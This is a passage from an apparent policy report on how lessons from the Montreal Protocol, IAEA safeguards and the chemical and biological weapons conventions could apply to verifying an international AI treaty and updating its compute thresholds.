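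Laurens, Hollway and Morin (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 environmental agreements and found that governments more often updated treaties that had well-developed institutions and clauses anticipating change. They contrast the convention on migratory species, which its parties have updated eleven times, with the 1977 convention against manipulating the environment as a weapon. Its parties have never updated it, although new techniques for such manipulation have appeared since.

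The Montreal Protocol has one of the quickest procedures, called adjustment. *Article 2* of the original text, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the steps. Expert panels first assess the science and the available substitutes. Any proposal to cut a chemical further must then reach the parties at least six months before they meet. If the parties can't reach consensus at the meeting, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they account for at least half of all parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals. (A later amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities of developing and developed countries.) The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, six months after official notice, without ratification by national parliaments.

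At their June 1990 meeting in London, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used both adjustment and ordinary amendment. The adjustments, which tightened the limits on chemicals already controlled, took effect on 7 March 1991, as the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) records. The London Amendment, which added new chemicals and a fund for developing countries, required ratification. According to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*, it took effect in 1992, and it took until 2014 for every party to ratify it and the next three amendments.

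Later changes to the Montreal Protocol followed the same pattern, with adjustments taking effect faster than amendments. Adjustments agreed in Vienna on 7 December 1995 took effect on 5 August 1996, eight months later, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Counting the six months' notice before the meeting, an adjustment needs about 14 months from proposal to effect. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists seven meetings at which the parties adopted adjustments, the latest in 2018. The Kigali Amendment of October 2016, which extended the Protocol to a new family of refrigerants, took more than two years to enter into force, after six years of discussion about whether to begin negotiations.

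Shipping treaties rely on tacit acceptance, in which a government's silence counts as consent. The older method required two-thirds of the parties to accept each amendment formally, so an amendment could fail without opposition if too many governments did not get around to accepting it. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea between 1966 and 1973, but none gathered enough acceptances to take effect, according to *Conventions*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

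Under the convention that replaced it in 1974, an amendment to most of the technical annexes instead takes effect by default after a fixed period, normally two years and never less than one. It is blocked only if more than a third of the parties object, or if parties that own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. IMO gives the usual time as 18 to 24 months. After the attacks of September 2001, governments took just over a year to draft security rules for ships and ports. Steamship Mutual's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002), a notice from a ship insurer, reports that they adopted the rules in December 2002 for application from July 2004. The rules therefore became binding almost three years after the attacks, despite an obvious emergency and a fast procedure.

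### The Novichok listing

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a faster procedure for changing its lists of chemicals, called Schedules, but governments first used it more than 20 years after the treaty took effect. In March 2018 someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent from the Novichok family, one of several that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. None of these families was on the Schedules. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s, but according to *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020), they kept quiet during the negotiations to protect their sources and to avoid advertising a new weapon.

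In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to Schedule 1, which carries the strictest controls. Five weeks later Russia, which denied any part in the attack, made its own proposal. Its five elements included some chemicals the United States had once studied. The treaty's Executive Council endorsed the Western proposal in January 2019 and declined to endorse the Russian one. In April, just inside the 90-day limit, Russia objected to the Western proposal, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all the parties.

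Before the conference met, Russia dropped the element that other states found unjustified, and on 27 November 2019 the parties adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, the date that the treaty's agency, the OPCW (2019), had announced. This was just over 19 months after the first proposal and 27 months after the poisoning. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation" at a time when the parties were quarrelling bitterly over Syria. Russia delayed the change and won additions to it, but could not stop it by objecting alone.

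The delay still left a possible loophole. In April 2018 Russia said it would demolish the site where, according to former Soviet scientists, chemists had developed the Novichoks. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would never have to declare the site if the demolition was complete before the new lists took effect. They also identify another Novichok family, described in a Russian whistleblower's book, that is missing from the new lists.

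Negotiators have been less willing to allow quick changes to inspection rules than to technical lists. The faster procedure in Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention does not apply to the main rules on challenge inspections. Similarly, according to the Federation of American Scientists, parties to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty can change the list of monitoring stations quickly, but changing the rules for on-site inspection requires a full amendment. Any party can block an amendment by voting against it, or by voting for it and then failing to ratify it. An AI treaty with similar rules could update its technical lists in a year or two, but its inspectors' powers might not change for decades.

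### Bans on things not yet invented

Novichok nerve agents were illegal as weapons long before the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention listed them, because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. This rule, called the general-purpose criterion, covers chemicals that no one has made yet, so new ones do not put the treaty out of date.

The lists determine what states must declare and what inspectors routinely visit. Before June 2020, the general ban covered Novichoks, but the Schedule 1 rules did not require a government to report a laboratory that made them or open it to routine inspection. Kelle warns that a list can never fully implement a general prohibition, and recommends that the parties reaffirm the general-purpose criterion so that states do not treat unlisted chemicals as permitted.

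An AI treaty could combine the same two elements. It could ban, for example, any system that lets its user build a biological weapon, however the system was trained, and use a compute threshold only to decide which training runs to examine. Better algorithms would not make the ban obsolete. But nobody would check whether developers who stayed below the threshold complied with the ban, just as nobody checked the Novichok laboratories before 2020.

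### How long a compute threshold lasts

Suppose that governments sign a treaty under which any training run above $10^{25}$ operations needs approval, because that is how much compute it currently takes to produce some dangerous capability. If better methods divide the compute needed by $r$ every year, then after $t$ years a developer needs

$$C(t) = \frac{10^{25}}{r^t}$$

If the compute needed to build a system with a given capability falls by a factor of $r = 3$ each year, a requirement of $10^{25}$ falls to $10^{25}/9$, or about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$, after two years. A developer could then build what the treaty was meant to control with a ninth of the compute that triggers the rule.

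A threefold yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability is near the low end of current estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, lists three estimates in which the compute needed halves every six to eight months, or falls roughly three- to fourfold a year. One of them, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is inferred from the falling price of running models, so it is only indirect evidence about training. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, puts the fall at severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more.

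MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, estimating that the compute needed to reach a given capability level fell about 60-fold a year. MIRI is a non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of more advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, the analysis finds the models that reached it with the least compute so far and measures how fast that minimum fell. The result depends heavily on how one combines the levels, since an average with weights chosen by judgement gives 60 and the median gives 16.

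The table shows how many times less compute a developer would need by the time a new rule took effect, assuming the old threshold was exactly right when the procedure began.

| Procedure | Time taken | Falling 3× a year | Falling 10× a year | Falling 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | 14 months | 4 | 15 | 120 |
| Novichok listing | 19 months | 6 | 40 | 750 |
| Tacit acceptance, at its slower end | 24 months | 9 | 100 | 3,600 |
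| New treaty, on Guest's estimate | 4 years | 81 | 10,000 | 13 million |

If the appropriate threshold falls threefold a year, the quicker procedures can roughly keep up, provided that the parties set each new threshold several times lower than seems necessary at the time. If it falls tenfold a year, even a threshold set by an adjustment on the Montreal model would be 15 times too high by the time it took effect. The last row matters less than it seems, because negotiators can change the threshold until they sign.

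The lower rates may already be out of date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Capability also rises when developers use more compute, so the finding does not prove that $r$ has grown, but a treaty based on the old pace could fall behind.

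Thresholds might last longer than the table implies, because some improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that is worth twice the compute in a tiny run and a thousand times the compute in a run of $10^{25}$ operations. It also discusses research that attributes most of the measured progress to a few methods of this kind. If that is right, developers well below the threshold gain less than the average rate of progress suggests.

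Governments could also write yearly reductions in a compute threshold into the treaty, so that the rule would tighten instead of loosen while they negotiated changes. The original Montreal Protocol scheduled its cuts in CFCs years in advance, including a halving that would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

Before long, though, a falling threshold would reach ordinary computing. An NVIDIA H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, can perform about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, $10^{25}$ operations would take 10,000 chips a month, which is hard to hide. If the threshold fell tenfold a year for three years, it would reach $10^{22}$ operations, which ten chips could perform in a month. Inspectors would have to watch universities and small companies, and would lose the advantage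 of regulating something large and visible. If it fell threefold a year instead, the threshold after three years would be equivalent to running about 370 chips for a month, which is more manageable. Faster procedures can therefore extend the useful life of a compute threshold by some years if the threshold falls slowly, but by much less if it falls quickly.

### What happens to consent

The faster procedures work by taking away some of each state's control over its own obligations. A government that ratified the Montreal Protocol in 1988 could be bound by a stricter limit in 1991 without a vote in its parliament. Critics worry most about small states, which may lack the diplomats to follow every technical committee and object in time. With AI, large states would also have much at stake, since lowering a compute threshold could halt projects worth billions of dollars.

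Defenders answer that states consent to the procedure when they join, and that negotiators limit what it can do. Montreal adjustments apply only to chemicals already under control. The tonnage test in the shipping rules protects states with large fleets, and each of the three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty can veto amendments. A state that finds a change intolerable can usually withdraw. Letting states opt out of individual changes protects consent more directly, but it leaves parties bound by different rules. The Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants began with 12 substances, and of the next 20, China accepted 11, India eight and Australia none. An AI rule would be of little use if the states with the chips opted out.

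The reply is convincing for refrigerants and ship safety, where most governments wanted the rules updated and those who lost out could adapt, but less so for AI. Environmental agreements that include the United States or Russia are more likely than others to require every party's consent to an amendment. American courts have also resisted law-making by treaty bodies. In 2006 a federal appeals court considered a decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. It treated the decision as a political commitment that it could not enforce as law, partly because it doubted that Congress could give such power to an international body.

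In an agreement between the United States and China, neither country could be outvoted. A faster procedure for changing the threshold would still spare them a new round of ratification each time, which could save years, but only when both governments wanted the change.

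## Nuclear safeguards as a model

Updating a treaty's rules achieves little if nobody can tell who is obeying them, and critics doubt that outsiders could tell with AI. Supporters of AI treaties often reply by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have checked civilian nuclear programmes since the 1960s by tracking uranium and plutonium. Some researchers think an international agency could track AI chips in much the same way.

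### What the inspectors count

The IAEA tracks nuclear material because nobody can contain the knowledge of how to make a bomb. Panda, in a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), notes that Manhattan Project scientists understood this before their first test. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that producing the material is the hardest step in making a weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb is relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and give off radiation.

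The IAEA's basic unit is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. Each kind of material also has a timeliness goal, which is the longest the IAEA wants to go without noticing that a significant quantity has disappeared. The goals roughly match the time a state would need to turn the material into a weapon.

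| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, rather than one, because a state would first have to separate the plutonium chemically from intensely radioactive waste. The IAEA (2025) cited its one-month goal for highly enriched uranium when it told Iran in July 2025 that a check of that material was overdue.

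A check starts with the state's own declaration. Each plant submits a physical inventory listing, which itemises the type, quantity, form and location of all the nuclear material there (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Inspectors compare the listing with the plant's books, count the containers, and weigh and sample some of them. Between visits, cameras watch the places where someone could remove material. Seals show whether anyone has opened a container, so inspectors do not have to measure its contents again each time.

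The IAEA's safeguards work is modest in scale for a worldwide system. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. In 2024 it made just over 3,000 verifications at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, or slightly more than two per location on average.

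### A balance that never quite balances

At intervals, usually once a year, a plant that handles nuclear material in bulk stops, measures everything it has and closes its books. The difference between what should be there and what is there is the "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

$$\text{MUF} = B + R - S - E$$

Here $B$ is the stock at the beginning, $R$ the receipts, $S$ the shipments and $E$ the stock at the end. Take an imaginary plant that begins the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 800 kg, ships 790 kg and ends with 206 kg:

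$$\text{MUF} = 200 + 800 - 790 - 206 = 4 \text{ kg}$$

On paper, half a significant quantity has vanished. But nobody can measure plutonium exactly when it is spread through solutions, powders and scrap. If the standard errors of the four figures are 1, 4, 2 and 2 kg, and the errors are independent, the standard error of the balance is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{1^2 + 4^2 + 2^2 + 2^2} = 5 \text{ kg}$$

A plant with no theft would often show a gap of 4 kg. If inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they should set the alarm threshold at $1.645\sigma$, or about 8.2 kg. A theft of exactly 8 kg would then have a slightly better than even chance of going undetected. To catch that theft 95 per cent of the time with the same false alarm rate, inspectors would need to reduce $\sigma$ to about 2.4 kg.

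Large plants make the problem much worse, because the errors grow with the amount of material. A reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel, can handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With a measurement error of 1 per cent, $\sigma$ is 80 kg, and the annual balance would reliably reveal a loss only if it reached about 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs. Calculating the balance every month would lower that threshold to roughly 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities. The IAEA therefore depends heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits at such plants. Accounting works far better where the material comes in separate items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies.

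### Iraq, North Korea and the Additional Protocol

Even perfect accounts of Iraq's declared nuclear material would not have exposed its secret efforts to enrich uranium. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and fuel at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, without finding anything missing. They discovered the enrichment work, which had gone on for years, only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them far wider access. One of Iraq's methods used huge electromagnets, a Manhattan Project technique that most outside experts considered obsolete. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors did not routinely enter.

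Iraq also came close to testing the timeliness goals. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it started a crash programme to turn the highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors into one bomb before the IAEA could react. The war ended the attempt. Baker concludes that the safeguards of the time, which focused on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although in every known case the weapons programme ended or came to light before it produced a bomb.

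In North Korea, inspectors had material to measure, and the same methods produced evidence against the country's first declaration. In that declaration, made in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the plant with cloths and took samples of plutonium and waste. The isotope plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when the plutonium was separated. After two years, about 9 per cent of the plutonium-241 has decayed into americium. The ratios in the samples pointed to several separations between 1989 and 1991. The waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors.

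North Korea had therefore made more plutonium than it admitted, but the IAEA could not tell whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American satellite images showed what looked like two hidden waste stores at the Yongbyon nuclear site. Inspecting them might have settled the question, but North Korea refused to let inspectors in, and in March 1993 it announced that it was leaving the treaty. The inspectors had caught a false declaration within months of arriving because the evidence was physical and North Korea did not know how much they could learn from it. An AI inspectorate would need chip records that are similarly hard to falsify.

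The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a stronger set of inspection rules, in May 1997, six years after the discoveries in Iraq. Each state decides whether to accept it, and a state that does must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, fuel research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, exports of sensitive equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice if the building is on a site where they are already working. They can also take environmental samples at other locations if they have questions about a declaration. The state may protect commercial secrets, for instance by covering equipment, provided the inspectors can still answer the question that brought them there.

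Baker found no known major failure of safeguards in states that had accepted the Protocol. This record is encouraging but not conclusive, because some violations may have gone undetected and a state that plans to cheat has good reason not to accept the Protocol. North Korea never brought the Protocol into force. Syria had not done so by 2007, when Israel bombed a building there that the IAEA had not known about and later judged very likely to have been a reactor.

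The IAEA is careful about what it claims. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (2026) summarised the agency's findings for 2025. Of the 182 states whose safeguards agreements cover all their nuclear material, 138 also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of those states. In the other 63, it was still assessing whether there was undeclared material or activity, so it vouched only for the declared material. It also vouched only for declared material in 32 of the 44 states without a Protocol. Eleven more still used an outdated exemption for countries with little nuclear material and received no conclusion. The last was Iran, where inspectors could not check material at sites bombed in June 2025. The IAEA thus gave its full assurance to about 41 per cent of the 182 states, though many of the rest have hardly any nuclear industry.

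### Chips in place of plutonium

The case for tracking chips rests on the features that make nuclear material convenient. With so few makers of advanced chips, an agency could start counting at the factory, and the chips that train frontier models sit together in large buildings. Unlike plutonium in a tank, they are also separate items that can have serial numbers, so an honest inventory should balance almost exactly:

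$$\text{missing chips} = \text{starting stock} + \text{arrivals} - \text{departures} - \text{scrap} - \text{final stock}$$

Even a small percentage of missing chips would still matter. If a country had a million chips like NVIDIA's H100 and inspectors lost track of 1 per cent, those 10,000 chips could perform a training run of $10^{25}$ operations in a month.

Baker, then at Stanford University, made an early and detailed case for learning from nuclear inspections. He considered only the training of models on large numbers of specialised chips, with compliance checked by mechanisms built into the chips. For each obstacle he expected, he asked whether governments had accepted something at least as difficult in a nuclear agreement.

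One obstacle is secrecy, since inspections might reveal where data centers are and what runs in them. Baker answers that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based nuclear weapons. He thinks companies could accept inspectors near their machines if the checks did not expose data or software. From rough calculations, he estimates that inspecting data centers would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, provided that consumer chips could not be used to evade the rules. The remaining obstacle is that no AI inspectorate exists to build on, but the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. Nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors at first, and the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range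 ones.

Baker's optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system that they can expand quickly when they want to. He also concedes that states may tolerate less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they worry about it less. Fear of AI has grown since his 2023 study. His comparison shows that governments have accepted similar burdens before, but they may not accept them again for a technology they value differently.

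Krawec reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools individually rather than asking whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. The IAEA draws on what states report, what its inspectors collect, and other information such as news, satellite images and tips from governments. Krawec attributes much of its success to comparing these sources with each other, so that a false declaration would have to match evidence the state does not control to go undetected.

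She discusses three of the tools at length and rates how easily someone could adapt them to AI:

| IAEA tool | Version for AI | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of public information, updated twice a day and checked by analysts | A public database of model releases, research papers, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's obligations | Developers publish compute use, incidents and the results of safety tests | Medium |
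| Physical inventory listings | Confidential reports of all the hardware in a data center | Low |

Krawec gives the lowest rating to hardware inventories, the tool most central to nuclear safeguards, for a political reason. She calls them conceptually sound but notes that no international body has the power to demand them. A treaty could create such a body, so the low rating is a poor argument against a treaty. It does suggest that work on the other two tools need not wait for one.

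### Where the comparison fails

Chips have far more legitimate users than plutonium does. Horowitz and Kahn consider the basic flaw in the nuclear comparison to be that AI is general-purpose, because rules for a specialised, dangerous material do not suit something much of the economy uses. Panda adds that private companies develop, make and distribute most of the world's compute, whereas states have always monopolised the material in weapons programmes. Private ownership alone is not a decisive objection, since safeguards already apply to commercial power companies. A bigger difficulty is that counting chips does not show what they are used for.

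AI chips resemble centrifuges more than plutonium, because counting them is not enough. Inspectors at an enrichment plant must check what the centrifuges are producing as well as how many there are. An inventory of AI chips would similarly have to come with evidence of what the chips had computed.

A more fundamental problem is that model weights can be copied. Material accounting can detect theft because a store that loses 8 kg of plutonium is 8 kg short. When someone steals a model's weights, the original file stays in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. Counting chips could still limit who trains large models and how many copies they can run at once, but it could not recall a model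 that had already spread.

The quantity of compute is also a weaker indicator of danger than the quantity of plutonium. Panda sums up the objection as "fissile material is not compute". Physics largely determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, so the IAEA could define its significant quantity, 8 kg, in advance. That figure is only a convention (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg), but it can stay in use for decades. The danger of an AI model depends on its data, training methods and design as well as its compute, so any "significant quantity" of compute would need constant revision as algorithms improved.

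In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay on the problems with the nuclear-AI analogy, Christopher LaRoche and Panda argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles giving the public a "generally usable, improvable, and potentially transformative capability". Gibbons (2026) cites their point in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* to explain how the harms arise differently. A president who orders a nuclear strike causes the damage directly, while the head of an AI company releases a model that other people may later use for attacks. Nuclear safeguards aim to stop a state from acquiring a weapon. An AI equivalent that covered only the training of models would miss much of what happens after their release.

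Inspectors might also have trouble recognising the event they were meant to prevent. Panda recalls that after American aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, experts still argued about whether the traces came from a bomb. President Truman apparently still had doubts well after that. An AI breakthrough may not leave any such trace, and even its makers may not recognise it immediately.

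The remaining limit is political. States without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Panda thinks it will be a "tall task" to find a similar bargain among countries that lead in AI, countries close behind and countries with little AI of their own.

The bargain also left the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises largely uninspected. They have only voluntary safeguards agreements, which let the IAEA choose from the civilian facilities each government offers and let the government withdraw material. If governments copied this arrangement for AI, inspectors would spend most of their time in countries that do not build frontier models, while the United States and China would remain mostly free to build what they liked.

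### What an AI inspectorate could borrow

LaRoche and Panda criticize the nuclear analogy, but in the accompanying essay Panda and McKeon call verification one of the areas in which the troubled analogy still offers useful guidance. The methods that transfer best do not depend on the physics of nuclear material. A state can declare its large data centers, and an agency can compare the declaration with power use, satellite images, chip sales and tips from other governments. Seals and cameras can show whether anyone has moved the machines between visits. The Additional Protocol's visits at two or 24 hours' notice offer a model for access to suspicious places, with arrangements to protect trade secrets.

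An AI agency would have to replace the rest of the system, and it would need separate rules for finished models. Inspection could still be useful, because an agency that could account for most large clusters would force a cheating state to use smuggled chips or smaller sites, which would probably slow it down.

More than 60 people attended the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable for which Panda wrote his paper. They doubted that governments could build a full AI equivalent of the nuclear non-proliferation system, and several favoured starting with small areas of agreement and regular meetings of experts. Baker's proposal for a limited system that can grow fits that approach, and the history of safeguards supports it. But the IAEA had time to learn from its mistakes. War exposed Iraq's programme before it had produced a bomb, and governments could then take six years to agree on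 better inspections. If the first, incomplete system missed a dangerous AI model, the model's makers might have copied it long before governments fixed the rules.

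## Chemical and biological weapons treaties as models

Nuclear inspectors track a rare material that few people need. Chemical and biological weapons are harder to control because ordinary factories can make them. A pesticide factory, for example, has much of the equipment needed for nerve agents. Data centers pose a similar problem because the same hardware can serve both ordinary and dangerous uses.

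Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into private factories around the world, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors.

### Inspecting ordinary factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three Schedules based on how dangerous they are and how useful they are in peacetime. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and VX, mustard gas, and the toxins ricin and saxitoxin, which have almost no peaceful uses. A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective gear. Schedule 2 consists mostly of ingredients with some commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which can be used to make either ink or mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene, which was a weapon in the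 First World War and is now a raw material for plastics.

The Convention also covers many plants, called "other chemical production facilities", that make none of these chemicals. A plant generally qualifies if it makes more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons. Inspectors are interested in these plants because their equipment could be used to make listed chemicals.

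Companies report to their own governments, which send yearly declarations to the OPCW. Britain, for example, submitted its declaration for 2024 on 18 March 2025, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. That August it declared what its Schedule 1 facilities expected to do in 2026.

Inspectors then visit a sample of the declared sites. They give 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 plant and can stay for up to four days. For Schedule 3 plants and other production facilities, they give five days' notice and normally stay one day. They compare the plant and its records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The American Chemical Society describes these routine visits as "cooperative events."

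The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Of these, 11 were at Schedule 1 sites, 49 at Schedule 2 sites and 10 at Schedule 3 sites. The remaining 130, almost two-thirds of the total, were at other chemical production facilities, which the treaty covers because of their general capacity.

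Inspectors rarely visit most chemical plants. By June 2014, states had declared more than 5,000 industrial sites, and the OPCW had inspected just over 2,000 of them in 17 years. If there are still about 5,000 sites, 200 visits a year would reach each one every 25 years on average, though inspectors visit the riskiest plants much more often. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but in March 2026 its Director-General warned that insecurity, travel costs and restrictions in several countries might make the 2026 plan unachievable. An AI inspectorate might have an easier task, because there are probably far fewer data centers capable of frontier training than chemical plants.

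The OPCW also supervises the destruction of old weapons. States have destroyed all 72,304 tonnes of their declared stockpiles, according to Ouvry, a company that makes protective equipment. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. Japan is still destroying munitions that its forces abandoned in China. By the end of January 2026, it had dealt with 149,378 of 174,417 declared items, or about 86 per cent. These totals leave out anything that states concealed, as Syria did.

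### Managed access

Inspectors in a working factory could learn trade or military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Convention therefore lets the host limit what inspectors see, under rules called managed access. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and have inspectors pick a number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. If the host withholds access to something, it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance another way.

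The host can also restrict chemical analysis to checking for listed chemicals. The OPCW's portable instruments can compare a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and report only the matches, so inspectors need not learn what else the plant makes. The agency's confidentiality policy covers the information they do collect. According to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025), the policy requires states to disclose enough to demonstrate compliance while protecting their legitimate secrets.

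Managed access works well for chemicals because inspectors can test for specific substances without needing to know how the rest of the factory operates. Sarin and its breakdown products, for example, have known chemical signatures. A comparable test for AI would have to reveal whether a developer had broken a rule without revealing how it trains its models.

### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

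Routine visits cover only declared sites, so investigating a secret one requires a challenge inspection. The 12 hours' notice that Wasil and colleagues mention is the minimum warning before inspectors arrive at the border. The host then has up to 108 hours to let them into the suspected area, so the process can take five days. Inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site in the meantime, and traces of chemicals are hard to remove completely. But in a data center, five days would be ample time to delete records and move a model elsewhere.

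The negotiators made challenge inspections difficult to block. Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that stopping one requires three-quarters of the Executive Council, or 31 of its 41 members. Trapp advised on the negotiations and later worked at the OPCW for 13 years. Although successive review conferences have told the OPCW to stay ready for a challenge inspection (OPCW, 2025), no state has ever requested one.

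One explanation is diplomatic. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, says that states tend not to invoke the procedure when the suspect has a powerful patron. The accuser may also have to reveal secret intelligence to direct inspectors to the right building, and if they find nothing, the accused can claim to have been cleared. The accused might retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's sensitive sites.

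States also have less confrontational options. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, parties should first try to settle their doubts by exchanging information whenever possible, though they keep the right to demand an inspection. Trapp reports that informal clarification, technical help and deadlines set by the Council resolved a range of failures to implement the treaty. Most of these failures were probably slow or incomplete paperwork and legislation, which are easier to resolve than a deliberate weapons programme.

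Governments can also act alone. In April 2025 the United States announced its finding that Sudan had used chemical weapons the year before, and imposed sanctions that June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*. It did not request a challenge inspection. Almost a year later, the OPCW Director-General told member states that he had received no "sufficiently substantiated request" for further action and that his staff could not investigate on their own initiative. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have demanded an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

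Ukraine got help without a challenge inspection by inviting OPCW experts onto its own territory. They have made three visits and confirmed that battlefield samples contained CS, a riot-control agent that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. This approach works when the evidence is on the victim's territory. It would not help a government that suspected a rival of secretly training an AI model, because all the evidence would be in the rival's country.

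A more favourable explanation is that challenge inspections deter cheating so well that nobody needs them. This is hard to rule out, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the United States has repeatedly accused other parties of violations in its official reports without demanding an inspection. An AI treaty that relied on one government formally accusing another could have the same problem, so Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that unusual computing activity should trigger inspections automatically.

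### The treaty without inspectors

Both conventions cover toxins, which are poisons made by living things. In February 2026, five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The OPCW Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill someone violates the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. He added that the Biological Weapons Convention could apply too.

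The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, and many officials thought such weapons had little military value, so verification seemed less urgent than for nuclear arms. Parties have since agreed to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and related activities, but many do not submit them. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

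The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that also made vaccines and other medical products. This civilian work gave it an innocent reason to own fermenters and employ microbiologists. At its height, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people.

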